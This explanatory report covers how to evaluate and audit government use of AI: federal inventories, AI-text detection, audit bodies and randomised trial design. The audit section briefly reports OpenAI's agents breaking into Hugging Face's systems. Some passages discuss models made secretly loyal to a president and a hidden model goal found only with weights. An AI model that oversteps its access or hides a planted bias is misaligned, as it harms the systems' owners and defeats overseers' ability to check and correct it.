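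*AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency* (Langevin, 2025) argues for public inventories of government AI systems, and gives the example of a model that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to catch fraudulent changes to bank details. If the model wrongly flagged a veteran's new account, his payment might not arrive. The public knows about the model because the department listed it. But the veteran could not find out from the inventory that the model had flagged him, nor could an evaluator find out how often it flagged honest people.

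*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) examines how the inventories changed as they grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Systems did not have identification numbers that stayed the same from year to year, so the researchers first linked entries with identical numbers or matching titles. They then used software to find other pairs with similar names and descriptions, and one researcher reviewed the most likely matches. They linked 1,332 entries from 2024 to entries from 2025, but could follow only 150 uses through all three years. They compared answers only where agencies had to answer in both years, to avoid mistaking a change in the rules for a change in how open agencies were.

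The inventory had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. OMB dropped questions about whether a system could act without direct human involvement and whether documentation was available for review. It also moved common commercial tools, which officials use most widely, to a separate form that collects the least information. Agencies use it to tick off tasks such as drafting documents or writing code. On that form, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but none had to say what data it handled or who supervised it.

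Agencies could also avoid questions by reclassifying a system. Of 272 linked uses that agencies had said affected rights or safety in 2024, 44 fell outside the high-impact category in 2025, so agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for them. Of these, 28 moved directly to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and agencies gave none for 18. The other 16 moved to a category that did require an explanation, but explanations in that category were often boilerplate. All 32 Justice Department entries in it used the same sentence. Some of these changes may have been correct, but a reader of the inventory cannot tell which.

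Other answers disappeared. In 2024 Veterans Affairs reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left that question blank, with no sign that the system had changed. Das and colleagues found that whether answers were gained or lost depended mostly on the agency. When agencies were asked whether a system had security approval, 110 linked uses gained an answer, 105 of them at the Justice Department, and 89 lost one, 84 of them at Veterans Affairs, so a government-wide count would mostly reflect how those two departments filled in the form.

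The study shows only what agencies reported doing. Its automatic matching probably missed systems that agencies had renamed or merged. It has little data to compare on the most important safeguards, because agencies had to answer the question on impact assessments in both years for only 26 linked uses. Blank answers could also be temporary. Veterans Affairs completed its answers for most uses after a deadline in April 2026 and moved the rest to categories that no longer required them.

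Das and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers, a public log of changes to the questions, and a stated reason whenever a use moves into or out of a high-risk category. They also want the public files to show whether a missing answer is late, withheld or no longer required. These fixes should take little work, and the identification numbers would help evaluators most. Evaluators could use the start date in the inventory to see when an office gained a tool, but only if they can follow the same tool from year to year.

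The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and AI in national security systems are exempt from the inventories. Agencies also leave out information they should report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed in 2023. FedScoop reported that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis system, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. Agencies state the benefits they expect from a system, but OMB gives them no field for the benefits they measured.

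### Traces of AI in published documents

Outsiders can look for signs of AI use without waiting for an agency to report it. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) collected 3,068 public documents from four American and six Chinese sources. They ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates what fraction of a text an AI system wrote. They compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with a baseline from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use.

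In 2021 all ten sources scored close to zero. By 2026 four of them showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The average score was 0.07 for the Chinese sources and 0.05 for the American ones, with wide and overlapping margins of error, so the pilot does not show that either government uses AI more. China's internet regulator scored 0.13, its science ministry 0.11, and *Military Review*, a US Army journal, 0.10. A score of 0.10 could mean that AI wrote a tenth of every article, or all of one article in ten.

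*Military Review* is interesting because the Defense Department does not have to file an inventory. But serving officers and defence researchers write most of the journal's essays, so its score is not evidence of AI use in military planning. The White House science office showed no sign of AI writing, but the sample contained only five of its documents from 2026. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, scored 0.08 on 13 documents, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.20.

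Writers can evade the detector by paraphrasing, and there is little independent evidence that it works well in Chinese. Pangram also paid for part of the study, although Atkinson and O'Bryan cite independent tests that rated its detector highly. They would use rising scores only to decide where to look more closely, which seems right. The method cannot detect when an official asks an AI system for advice but writes the memo herself, and it does not measure whether AI made any decision better or worse.

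### Who can audit the government

Someone with access to the agency has to compare its reports with its records. Several bodies in the United States could do this, but each lacks something important.

| Body | Independence | Access to secrets | Technical skill | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Work inside the agency, and the president can dismiss them | Cleared staff, but some department heads can block sensitive audits | Varies by agency | Can demand agency records and subpoena outside documents |
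| GAO | Answers to Congress, and the president alone cannot remove its head | Cleared staff, but weak access to intelligence work | Has in-house technologists | Can demand agency records and usually sue for them |
| Congressional committees | A separate branch, but majorities may protect their own president | Often limited to a few members and staff | Small staffs that borrow experts | Subpoenas, hearings and control of budgets |
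| Courts | Federal judges serve for life | Judges can see secrets, but the government can claim a state-secrets privilege | Depend on expert witnesses | Can order an agency to stop, but only if someone sues |
| Private auditors | Outside government, but may depend on the agency for fees and access | Need clearance from the government they audit | Often the strongest | None beyond their contract |

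Inspectors general have the most direct access to the logs and can start work soonest, but they are the easiest to remove. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. GAO is safer from such pressure, and its review of the inventories shows it can check what agencies report. GAO would struggle most with intelligence agencies, because it cannot sue for records of activities the president designates as foreign intelligence. Forethought wants Congress to increase GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security.

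Committees have wide powers, but a subpoena fight with the executive branch can last for years, and their willingness to start one depends partly on party. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so committees will have a stronger motive to investigate how the Trump administration uses AI. They will also have a motive to look for scandals, though other findings about a benefits tool may be more useful.

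Courts can order an agency to stop, but people rarely sue over an AI system they do not know about. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that OMB's April 2025 rules kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals but dropped earlier duties to notify people and let them opt out. They found a similar gap in North Carolina, which tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but says that this creates no enforceable right. Officials in such a state can learn about their own systems from an inventory, but it gives residents no way to challenge those systems.

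Private auditors may know the most about AI, and much of the recent research on auditing concerns them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor of an AI company needs access to the inside of models, training processes, internal decisions and staff. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they want findings to expire when the system changes. They rank audits on four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

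Most of this would also apply to an agency. An auditor of a benefits office would need its logs, its waivers and interviews with its caseworkers, and a finding about version 4.1 might not hold for version 4.2. Independence is harder to arrange because a government, unlike an AI company, can revoke its auditor's security clearance.

How much access an auditor needs depends on what they are checking. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small programs to act as auditors and varied three resources: how far the programs could see inside a model, how many questions they could put to it, and how large they were. More questions and a larger program helped more than seeing inside when the task was to measure how differently a model treated two groups of people. But inside access was decisive for detecting a developer that passed off the model's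 response to one input as its response to another.

These were simulations, and the first two tasks used small models the researchers had built. Still, the results suggest that an inspector who wants to know whether a benefits tool disadvantages one group may do well with many test cases and no access to the model's internals. An inspector who suspects that someone has doctored the evidence needs to examine the internals.

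Companies have so far been able to limit such access even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three researchers were the only outside investigators. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. An agency that chose its own auditor could impose similar terms. GAO and the inspectors general have a legal right to most agency records, so they do not have to negotiate for them.

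An audit also needs to have consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders who check AI companies can usually warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The same is true of GAO and the inspectors general. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after being challenged, and an audit body could publish that count for its own work.

### When the tester has power over the developer

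CAISI and the NSA, the main federal testers of new models, both belong to the executive branch. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that this gives them a conflict of interest. They have much less reason to look for a model that secretly favours the president than for one that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state. If a model that favoured the president drafted memos, summarised evidence and analysed intelligence across the government, it could bias many decisions without anyone noticing.

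The executive branch also has ways to encourage such a bias. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The Commerce Department controls export licences for the chips that developers need, other agencies enforce antitrust law, and security approvals determine which products officials may buy. A company that depends on these decisions could make its model loyal without being asked, because it learns to guess what officials want, and officials who test the model can see whether it behaves that way.

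The Foundation cites a precedent from social media, but no case in which an American administration got a developer to plant a hidden bias. During the pandemic, Biden administration officials pressed platforms to remove posts that they considered misinformation. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The episode shows that officials will pressure technology companies, but the removal of a post is far easier to notice than a change in how a model weighs evidence.

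The Foundation accepts that an administration may have views on how models should behave and should review the ones it uses. As a customer, a government can also set requirements. According to Forethought, an existing executive order requires AI systems in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order is public, so people can dispute what "neutral" means.

Ending government testing would leave most of the pressure on AI companies in place, because the contracts, chip licences and antitrust cases would remain. It would also make the government worse at finding flaws that a developer or a foreign state had planted. Testing does add to the danger by letting officials check whether a company has complied. This is a good reason to add a second tester, but it does little to justify ending testing altogether.

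The Foundation wants Congress to set up that second tester, either within GAO or as a new body with similar protection from the president. It would have legal authority to test the models officials use and would report to Congress. Developers might welcome this, because they could tell an official who wanted a secretly loyal model that someone would discover the loyalty. They couldn't yet be sure of that, because in an experiment the Foundation cites, auditors uncovered a model's hidden goal only when they had its weights and training data, and most outside auditors get neither. A congressional tester without that access would offer little protection, and a majority in Congress loyal to the president might not press for the access.

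A cheaper safeguard would be to log every request officials make to a developer about a model's behaviour, and to give GAO and the relevant committees a copy of the log. For instance, a log of the talks before Anthropic's models returned would show whether officials asked for anything beyond stronger security. Logs would not show changes that a company made to its model without being asked.

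## Why can usage logs not show that access changed anything?

A usage log shows that officials used an AI system. Even if the log is perfect and joined to the case files, an evaluator sees only Y(1), the result with access, and can't compare it with Y(0), the result the same case would have had without access.

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, usage logs and one-off surveys can support the claim that AI use and some outcome are correlated, but not that access caused the outcome. The paper reserves causal claims for randomised trials. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* is less strict and accepts some careful comparisons without random assignment. It recommends making them with data that digital systems collect automatically.

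### Who chooses to use the tool

Suppose an agency gives an AI assistant to 1,000 caseworkers. Of these, 600 are experienced and close 30 cases a week each, and 400 are new and close 20. The assistant doesn't change anyone's speed, but experienced staff are keener to use it, and 450 of them do, compared with 100 of the new staff.

| Staff | Users | Cases per user | Non-users | Cases per non-user |
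|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 450 | 30 | 150 | 30 |
| New | 100 | 20 | 300 | 20 |
| All | 550 | 28.2 | 450 | 23.3 |

The agency could truthfully report that users close 21% more cases than non-users, but the whole gap arises because 82% of users are experienced, compared with 33% of non-users. Among staff with the same level of experience, users and non-users close the same number of cases on average.

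That correction works only because the agency recorded experience. Suppose the experienced staff's average of 30 cases a week combines two groups that the agency did not record: 300 people who get mostly simple cases and close 34 a week, and 300 who get disputed cases and close 26. If 270 people in the first group and 180 in the second use the assistant, experienced users average 30.8 cases and experienced non-users 27.6. The comparison within experience groups now shows a gap of more than three cases a week, even though the assistant still has no effect. The agency could start recording the type of case, but it would still know little about motivation, health or how helpful each person's supervisor is.

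People who adopt a tool early can differ greatly from their colleagues before they start using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a private software company between January 2024 and April 2026. Before the early adopters took up AI coding tools, they were already submitting nearly two standard deviations more code than their colleagues. In a bell-shaped distribution, that is roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top 3%.

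The researchers therefore used the logs to find when each developer started using AI, and compared the change in that person's output with the change in colleagues' output, rather than comparing users and non-users directly. Even so, their estimates of the average gain ranged from about 14% to 45%, depending largely on how they allowed for a company-wide rise in output. The two lowest estimates were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

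Organisations also decide for themselves whether to adopt AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which uses ChatGPT Enterprise records, found that the earliest adopters among American public companies were larger and more highly valued than average. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, warns that rising productivity could be a cause of AI adoption rather than a result, because it gives a bank more money to invest in AI. Similarly, a well-run benefits agency may be the first to try an AI assistant, and its claimants would have had shorter waits than others even without it.

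Evaluators who rely on logs can also mistake AI users for non-users. The ChatGPT Enterprise records do not cover other AI systems or personal accounts, so some people with no recorded use may be using AI every day. If AI helps, this mistake makes the benefit look smaller than it is.

### Comparing before and after

An agency could instead compare the same office before and after it gained access. Differences in staff experience then matter less, because most of the staff are the same people, but the comparison mixes the tool's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

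*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes two internal control offices in Brazil's Federal District whose staff learned to use free versions of commercial chatbots. At the health department's office, which handles disciplinary cases, the average processing time fell from 17.9 days in 2023 to 14.7 in 2024. At the economic development department's office, which checks contracts and spending, it fell from 34 days in 2024 to 17 in 2025.

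Gomes thinks that his training method is the simplest explanation for both improvements but does not claim to have proved it. He calls the evidence observational and notes that, at the same time, he took charge of each unit and staff reorganised how documents moved through it. He also discloses that he designed the method, taught the course and signed the official report on the health office. In support of his explanation, he points out that times fell in two very different offices, that staff did not produce fewer documents per case, and that the gains were largest in the kinds of work the method was meant to help.

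These points make coincidence less likely, but his tables contain further reasons for doubt. The health office processed 1,581 cases in 2024, down from 1,752, and the lighter caseload could have shortened waits without AI. This can't explain the change at the other office, where cases rose from 256 to 336. The Federal District's School of Government approved the course only on 22 July 2024, so more than half of the health office's first "AI year" had passed before staff could take it in its approved form. Gomes also counts a 23% rise in the health office's official letters as a gain, but they had risen by 22% the year before.

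*Principles and Guidelines* warns that an earlier measurement of the same people is no substitute for a randomised control group. Even a comparison with one similar office that didn't have the training would have helped. If that office's processing times had also fallen by a fifth in 2024, the health office's improvement would look much less impressive.

Before-and-after comparisons are especially misleading when an agency starts its pilot with the teams that have the worst recent results. Suppose every team averages 30 days per claim in the long run, but by chance takes 24 days in half of all quarters and 36 in the other half. The agency gives the assistant to the teams that took 36 days last quarter. In the next quarter, half of them take 24 days and half take 36, so their average falls to 30. The assistant appears to save six days per claim even though it had no effect. Statisticians call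 this regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly luck, so the next result tends to be closer to normal.

Some of the Brazilian gains may come from comparing against a weak year. Gomes reports that the economic development office increased its output of technical reports by 85%, from 66 in 2024 to 122 in 2025. But the office had produced 82 in 2023, and the rise from that year was 49%, which is still large.

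### Where the saved time goes

Agencies often ask staff how much time AI saves them, as the British government did in its trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. To answer, a caseworker has to guess from memory how long a letter would have taken without the tool, which is the same counterfactual that usage logs lack. She may remember a letter that took two minutes but forget the half hour she spent correcting another.

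People may misreport their use of AI or their satisfaction with it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the examples of people who overstate their satisfaction to seem tech-savvy and people who understate their use because they fear looking dependent on AI. He et al. cite early studies of code-completion tools in which developers thought well of the tools but researchers measured modest effects or none.

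Suppose the estimates are right and each of 1,000 caseworkers saves 20 minutes a day. Together they save 333 hours a day, equal to the working hours of about 42 people. Claimants benefit only if staff use those hours to decide claims sooner or more accurately. Staff might instead have a less exhausting day, which is worth something but is not what the agency promised claimants.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no meaningful productivity gain from AI adoption among large American companies. It suggests several possible reasons, including bottlenecks in work that AI doesn't speed up and firms that are slow to adjust their staffing. If slow adjustment is the main reason, gains may still appear later.

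Gomes similarly infers capacity from time saved. He multiplies the 3.26 days saved per case at the health office by 1,581 cases, divides the result by the new average processing time, and concludes that the office gained room for about 352 more cases. But these are elapsed days, counted from a case's arrival to its completion, and a case may spend most of them in a queue. Ten cases waiting on one desk for a day would count as ten days, even if nobody worked on them. The office processed 171 fewer cases than the year before. Gomes says it used the extra capacity to clear its backlog and do more preventive work, which may be true, but his calculation doesn't measure how much capacity it gained.

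Saving one person time can also create more work for another. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of submitted code changes roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and automated review expanded to make up the difference. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in quality, but this measure misses many kinds of defect.

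In a benefits office, the extra work might fall on supervisors who check drafts, on appeals staff, or on claimants who have to phone and ask what a letter means. An evaluation that measures only the caseworkers who have access to the assistant would miss this extra work.

Counts of activity also don't measure the value of the work. The software company's chief technology officer had set a target of doubling completed code changes per engineer, which the company reached after ten months. He and his colleagues checked whether developers had split their work into smaller changes to meet the target, and found that the typical change had become larger. They still caution that their checks "do not show the value of the added code". Similarly, a count of closed claims includes those wrongly refused as well as those correctly paid.

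The economic development office in Brazil issued 286 formal recommendations in 2025, which managers could ignore. It examined matters worth $94.8 million, but Gomes states that this figure does not represent money saved. His central estimate of the losses the office's advice might prevent is $2.8 million, based on probabilities he chose by judgement.

### What logs do establish

A good log can answer questions that concern only what officials did, because these don't require a counterfactual. If an official looked up his neighbour with no case to justify it, the log can be enough to prove the breach. An auditor can also use it to check whether staff kept to the permitted purposes and got the approvals they needed. To find out whether the assistant led to more snooping than the old database did, the auditor would need a comparison, because that question is causal.

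Logs also help explain disappointing results. In the Los Angeles pilot described earlier, caseworkers with access sent the chatbot about one prompt a week on average, so a large improvement in their work would have been surprising. An agency that finds such low use might try better training before looking for a better model. Without the log, the agency could easily conclude that the chatbot gives bad answers.

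Evaluators who run experiments also need logs, to check whether people with access used the tool and whether people without access used it anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends defining in advance what counts as following the assignment, for example using the tool for more than 80% of tasks. It also recommends giving each participant a single identifier, so that researchers can reliably link that person's starting position, use of AI and results.

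Once an agency has linked its logged cases to their outcomes, it can also watch for harm during normal use. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests collecting monitoring data automatically to spot early signs of unintended effects. A sharp rise in refusals among applications handled with the assistant would be a good reason to investigate, although staff might simply be using it on weaker applications.

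### When an unused system has an effect

Access to an AI system can change behaviour before anyone uses the system, or even if nobody ever does, so an empty usage log is not enough to conclude that access had no effect.

Suppose a benefits agency announces that it can now check applications with an AI fraud detector. Some people who had planned false claims decide not to apply. Some honest people also stay away because they fear being falsely accused. Even if the agency never runs the detector and its usage log stays empty, the announcement has changed who applies.

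When a government tests models before release, a developer that expects examiners to look for flaws may repair the obvious ones before it hands over the model. The examiners then find very little, and their records make the testing look pointless even though the prospect of it led to the repairs.

Access can also affect people inside an agency who never open the tool and so don't appear in the log as users. A manager who expects an AI assistant in the spring may leave vacancies unfilled over the winter, so claimants wait longer before anyone has logged in. *Principles and Guidelines* describes how people in a trial who know they lack AI access may get discouraged and put in less effort, or work harder to prove they can keep up. Others may benefit from templates that a colleague made with AI.

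An agency could abuse the deterrence argument by claiming that any unused system prevented crimes. An empty log is equally consistent with deterrence and with a useless system. To support the claim, the agency would have to show that fraud fell further where people knew about the detector than in similar places where they didn't. The claim is especially hard to defend if the agency keeps its access secret, because a detector can't deter people who don't suspect it exists.

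## How does giving access at random reveal its effect?

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets access, so keen staff and staff with easy cases are no more likely to get it than anyone else. The agency in the earlier example has 1,000 caseworkers and never recorded that 300 of them get mostly simple cases. If it gives the assistant to 500 caseworkers chosen at random, it can expect about 150 of those 300 to get access and about 150 to go without. In 95% of draws, between 136 and 164 of them will get access.

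The same is true of health, motivation and every other trait, recorded or not. The average results of the groups without and with access are therefore fair estimates of the average Y(0) and the average Y(1) for all 1,000 people. Subtracting the first from the second estimates the average effect of access, and the agency does not have to correct for experience or caseload first.

Random assignment is less likely to produce similar groups when few people take part. If an office has six fast caseworkers and six slow ones, more than half of all draws will split the fast ones unevenly. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a trial of AI assistants with software developers, acknowledges that its groups may also have been uneven, because the developers differed widely in how good they thought code had to be before they submitted it.

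An agency can reduce the problem by sorting staff into similar sets, such as experienced and new, and drawing names within each set. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this for trials with fewer than 500 people, using skill and familiarity with AI to form the sets. It also recommends that researchers document who made the draw, when, and with what software, which makes it harder for a manager to repeat the draw until it selects the people they want.

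A simple rule can replace a random draw if it is unrelated to performance. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, assigned 647 customer-service workers by employee number. Using the last digit works well, but giving access to everyone below a certain number would work badly because low numbers often belong to the longest-serving staff.

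### What to randomise

Trials are easier to run for software than for new buildings because administrators can switch accounts on and off. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, which supplements the Magenta Book (the UK Treasury's manual on evaluation), therefore tells officials to consider a trial before other methods. Officials can choose from at least seven designs.

| What chance decides | When it suits | Main weakness |
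|---|---|---|
| Which people get access | Staff work separately | Colleagues may share answers |
| Which offices get access | Staff share work or a supervisor | Needs many offices |
| Which cases staff handle with AI | Few staff, many similar cases | Habits carry over between cases |
| On which days or weeks each person has AI | Few staff, short tasks | Habits carry over, and switching is disruptive |
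| Who gets access now and who waits | Everyone will get access in the end | No comparison once the wait is over |
| In what order offices start | Licences or trainers arrive in batches | Few offices still lack access near the end |
| Who gets training or reminders | Everyone already has access | Imprecise if reminders barely change use |

Randomising by person is usually simplest. In an invented example in the UK guidance, a department gives an AI tool to a random group of civil servants who write briefing notes for ministers. Those with the tool take 3 hours 15 minutes per note, against 4 hours 55 minutes for the others. Experts who do not know which notes involved AI score the two groups almost equally, at 80% and 81%. Hiding this from the scorers matters because staff know whether they have the tool, and a supervisor who likes AI might mark its users generously.

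A department with few staff can get more data by having each person work both with and without AI. In the guidance's example, 12 grant officers have 20 working days to assess applications, and a new draw each day decides which six use the AI system. That gives 120 officer-days with AI and 120 without (the guidance gives 60 of each, apparently by mistake). Each officer's days with AI are compared with the same officer's days without it, so differences between fast and slow officers largely cancel out. But 120 days of work by the same 12 people provide much less information than one day from each of 120 people, and what officers learn from the AI carries over to their days without it.

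The same carry-over can happen when access is randomised case by case. Staff can also skew the trial by choosing which cases enter it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in which 57 software developers listed tasks they planned to do, and each task was then randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks off the list because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR concluded that its results probably understated how much AI speeds up this work. An agency can avoid most of this problem by drawing cases straight from the incoming queue, so that staff cannot hold any back.

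Waiting lists and phased starts both give access to everyone eventually. Suppose 40 offices are due to get an AI assistant, 10 each month, in random order. In the first month, the agency can compare the 10 offices that have the assistant with the 30 that don't. The split is 20 and 20 in the second month, and 30 and 10 in the third. Because the agency compares offices within the same month, it avoids mistaking a seasonal rise in claims for an effect of AI. By the fourth month every office has the assistant and the comparison ends, so this design cannot show what happens after a year of use.

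If everyone already has access, the agency can still randomise encouragement, for example by inviting half the staff to a training session. This measures the effect of the invitation. Estimating the effect of using AI takes another step. Most other trials need that step too, because some people who get access never use it.

### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

Suppose an agency offers an assistant to a random half of its caseworkers. Those it offers the assistant close 1.5 more cases a week, on average, than the rest. This is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they used AI:

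**intention-to-treat effect = average result of those offered access − average result of those not offered it**

In this example, 60% of the staff who got the offer use AI, and so do 10% of the others, who found a similar tool for themselves. It is tempting to compare users with non-users, but that would bring back the self-selection that the draw removed. The agency should instead divide the effect of the offer by the difference it made to use:

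**effect on those whose use depends on the offer = 1.5 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 3 cases a week**

The division works because the draw makes the two halves alike. About 10% of staff in each half would use AI with or without the offer, and 40% would not use it either way. The offer does not change what these people do, so it should not change their results. The average gain of 1.5 cases must therefore come from the remaining 50%, who use AI only if they get the offer. Because they are half the staff, they must gain 3 cases each on average. Statisticians call these people compliers and their average gain the complier average causal effect.

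That result depends on assumptions that the random draw does not guarantee. The offer must change how many people use AI, or the agency would be dividing by zero. It must not deter anyone who would have used AI without it. It must also affect results only by changing who uses AI, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the offer came with a training day on benefit rules that by itself helped everyone close half a case more a week. Then AI use accounts for only 1 of the 1.5 extra cases, and the effect on compliers is 2 rather than 3.

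Weak encouragement makes such errors much larger. Suppose a reminder email raises use from 30% to 35%, but also prompts staff to work harder and close 0.1 more cases a week. The calculation divides that 0.1 by the 0.05 increase in use, which produces a false gain of 2 cases a week for each complier.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers treat the intention-to-treat effect as their main result and the complier effect as a check. That is the right order for an agency deciding whether to buy licences for everyone, because it will pay for staff who never log in and so needs to know the average effect of the offer across all its current staff. The complier effect is more useful for deciding whether to spend money on increasing use, though staff who ignored the first offer may gain less from the tool than those who accepted it.

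### How many people a trial needs

The number of people the trial needs depends on how small an effect the agency wants to detect, compared with how much people differ anyway. The standard deviation is the usual measure of those differences. If it is 5 cases a week, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 1 case a week.

The agency also has to choose two error rates. A significance level of 5% means that when a tool has no effect, the trial will wrongly suggest one about once in 20 times. A power of 80% means that when the effect is as large as the agency planned for, the trial will detect it four times out of five. For two groups of equal size, the number of people in each is:

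**n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²**

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The values of z come from the bell curve, and are 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. With d = 0.2, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 / 0.04, or about 393 people in each group. Halving the effect to 0.1 quadruples the number to about 1,570. Low use therefore means a trial needs more people. If the assistant helps each complier by 0.4 standard deviations, the effect of the offer is 0.2 when half of the staff are compliers, and 0.1 when a quarter are.

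An agency that randomises offices needs more people, because colleagues share managers, local rules and types of claimant. The second person in an office therefore adds less information than the first. To allow for this, the agency multiplies the sample by

**1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

where m is the number of people in each office and ρ is the correlation between the results of people in the same office. With 20 people per office and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The trial then needs about 766 people in each group, which means 39 offices with the assistant and 39 without. A small state may not have that many.

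Many trials are too small to detect modest effects. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 specialists about studies they had run on how AI access changes human performance. The median study had 110 participants, which is enough to detect an effect of about 0.53 standard deviations if they are split into two equal groups. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes a planned trial that will give 30 Sri Lankan officials an AI system for searching policy research and compare them with 30 others. According to the paper, the trial can reliably detect only effects of 0.73 standard deviations or more. If it finds no effect, the system could still have a useful effect smaller than that.

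### Is 5% strict enough?

*Principles and Guidelines* proposes a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. It allows looser levels for direct repeats of earlier trials and for very large trials that publish their plans in advance. The paper argues for the strict level because the field is young, researchers have many ways to analyse the same data, and early mistakes could set bad precedents.

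A stricter significance threshold prevents many false findings when most tools do nothing. Suppose agencies test 100 tools, of which ten work, in trials with 80% power. They can expect to detect eight of the ten. At the 5% significance level, they can also expect to report four or five false effects among the 90 useless tools, so more than a third of their findings would be wrong. At the 0.5% level, they can expect less than one false effect.

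This protection requires a larger trial or lowers the chance of detecting a real effect. At a threshold of 0.005, the trial above needs 666 people in each group instead of 393, or 65 offices instead of 39. If the agency tightens the threshold without enlarging the trial, its chance of detecting a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations falls from 80% to about 50%. The Sri Lankan trial would have the usual 80% chance only if the effect were about 0.94 standard deviations.

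The strict threshold suits a researcher who claims that AI improves public services in general. It suits an agency less well when it is deciding about one tool and could reverse the decision next year. It would be a bad rule for harms, because an agency should not ignore evidence that an assistant seems to raise wrongful refusals just because that evidence passes the 0.05 level but not 0.005. For benefits and harms alike, officials learn more from the estimated effect and its margin of error, which *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to report, than from a pass or a fail. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its 33 guidelines makes research better.

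### When the AI changes, or the control group has it too

Suppliers may update a model during a trial without telling anyone. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone with access at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If some staff get the update before others, people in the same group are using different tools and the result is hard to interpret.

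*Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version throughout the trial and checking whether the results depend on any change that happens anyway. An agency can require a fixed version in its contract, with an exception for urgent security repairs. The UK guidance lists stability as one test of whether a trial is feasible. Its example of the grant officers passes because the eligibility rules and the review process will stay the same, but that is not enough, since the AI system could still change.

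Staff in the control group can also use AI that the agency did not give them, such as a chatbot on their phones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, points out that even an ordinary web search may now return an answer written by AI. In the example above, 10% of the control group used AI. If 50% had, the offer would have raised use by only 10 percentage points, and the average gain would have been 0.3 cases a week instead of 1.5. The agency would need 25 times as many people to detect this smaller gain, even though the assistant helped each complier as much as before.

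To detect or prevent AI use in the control group, *Principles and Guidelines* suggests activity logs, screen recordings and technical restrictions. These work on office computers but not on private phones. The specialists in the interviews also suggested an amnesty after the trial, in which people can admit to having used AI without penalty, so that researchers can exclude their data. Asking is useful, but excluding people is risky because those who broke the rule may be the keenest workers in the control group, and without them the group would look worse than it was. *Echoes of AI* did something similar when it moved a developer from the control group to the AI group after finding that the developer had used AI. It is safer to keep everyone in their randomly assigned group and use the admissions to estimate how much AI the control group used.

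Soon it may be impossible to find staff who work without AI. *Cyborg evals*, a post on an online forum, proposes comparing people who use the current AI with people who use the next version. This measures the effect of switching AI systems rather than the effect of having one, but that is often useful when staff already use free chatbots and their agency wants to know whether an official assistant would do better.

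An assistant's effects on colleagues who don't use it can bias the comparison in either direction. The assistant looks less useful than it is if the control group borrows templates made with AI, and more useful if AI drafts overload a shared supervisor and delay the control group's cases. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends randomising whole groups of people who affect each other, which usually means offices, including their supervisors. This requires a larger sample, which the agency has to pay for.

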